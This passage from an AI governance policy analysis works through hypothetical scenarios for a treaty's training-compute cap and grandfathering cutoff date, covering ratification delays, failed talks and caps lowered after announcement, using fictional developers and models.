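In the first scenario, the talks succeed in 12 months, the treaty enters into force on 1 March 2028, and the cutoff does not change. In the earlier example of three developers, Alder 1, Alder 2 and Birch 1 are exempt, and the largest of them took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Birch 2, Alder 3 and Cedar 1 go into storage, as do Heron and Egret. By then Birch has been able to sell Birch 2 for seven months, and it could get the model back on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. Alder has to stop training Alder 4.

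If ratification is slow and the treaty enters into force after 36 months, on 1 March 2030, it is 18 months late under paragraph 3. The cutoff then moves six months later, to 1 September 2027. Birch 2 and Heron become exempt, with Heron qualifying on the last possible day. The largest exempt models still took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. If the cutoff were at entry into force, the largest exempt models would have taken about 125 times as much compute from ordinary growth alone.

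This outcome is hard on Alder's customers, who lose Alder 3 after using it for 29 months. It also shows a flaw in the clause. Alder 3 finished on 1 October 2027, so another three months of delay would have made it exempt, and Alder would have had a strong incentive to lobby for that delay. Leaving out paragraph 3 would remove the incentive, but governments would then have to defend an even older cutoff. Paragraph 4 limits the problem by ending the scheme after four years. The cutoff can move only to 1 January 2028 in that time, so delay could never make Alder 4 or Cedar 1 exempt.

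If the talks fail, the harm depends on how soon they fail. If governments can't agree on a full draft by 1 September 2027, the cutoff lapses after six months. Rivals' largest training runs would have grown about 2.2-fold in that time, which would put a developer that had held back at a disadvantage, but it could probably catch up. If governments publish a draft and a major country then refuses to ratify it, the cutoff could formally remain in place until March 2031, even though hardly anyone still expects it to take effect. Governments should declare the talks over as soon as they give up on them.

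If the treaty fails, no company has to seal or delete anything, because paragraph 2 applies only once the treaty enters into force. The failure would still make a second attempt harder, because developers that ignored the first cutoff would have benefited and would be less likely to take the next one seriously.

### If the cap changes after the announcement

Negotiators might announce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and decide on 1 January 2028 to lower it to 10²⁴. A hypothetical model, Wren, that finished training in June 2027 using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have been well within the announced cap. If the negotiators simply replaced the number in paragraph 1, Wren would lose its exemption under a cutoff that had never applied to models of its size.

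The fair solution is to give each cap its own cutoff date. Models above 10²⁵ FLOP would keep the cutoff of 1 March 2027, so Egret would still fail. For models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff would be 1 January 2028, the day governments announced the lower cap, so Wren would be exempt.

Developers that expected the change could rush to train models before the second date. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and takes less than three days on 100,000 chips. Dozens of companies could afford one, so even a few weeks of rumours might add many models just under the old limit.

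Governments could avoid this by announcing the lowest cap they might adopt and raising it later if the talks require it. Some developers would then postpone runs that the final treaty turned out to allow. If the cap rose from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, Egret would be legal without any exemption, and a rival that had cancelled a similar run out of caution could start again, though it would have lost time.
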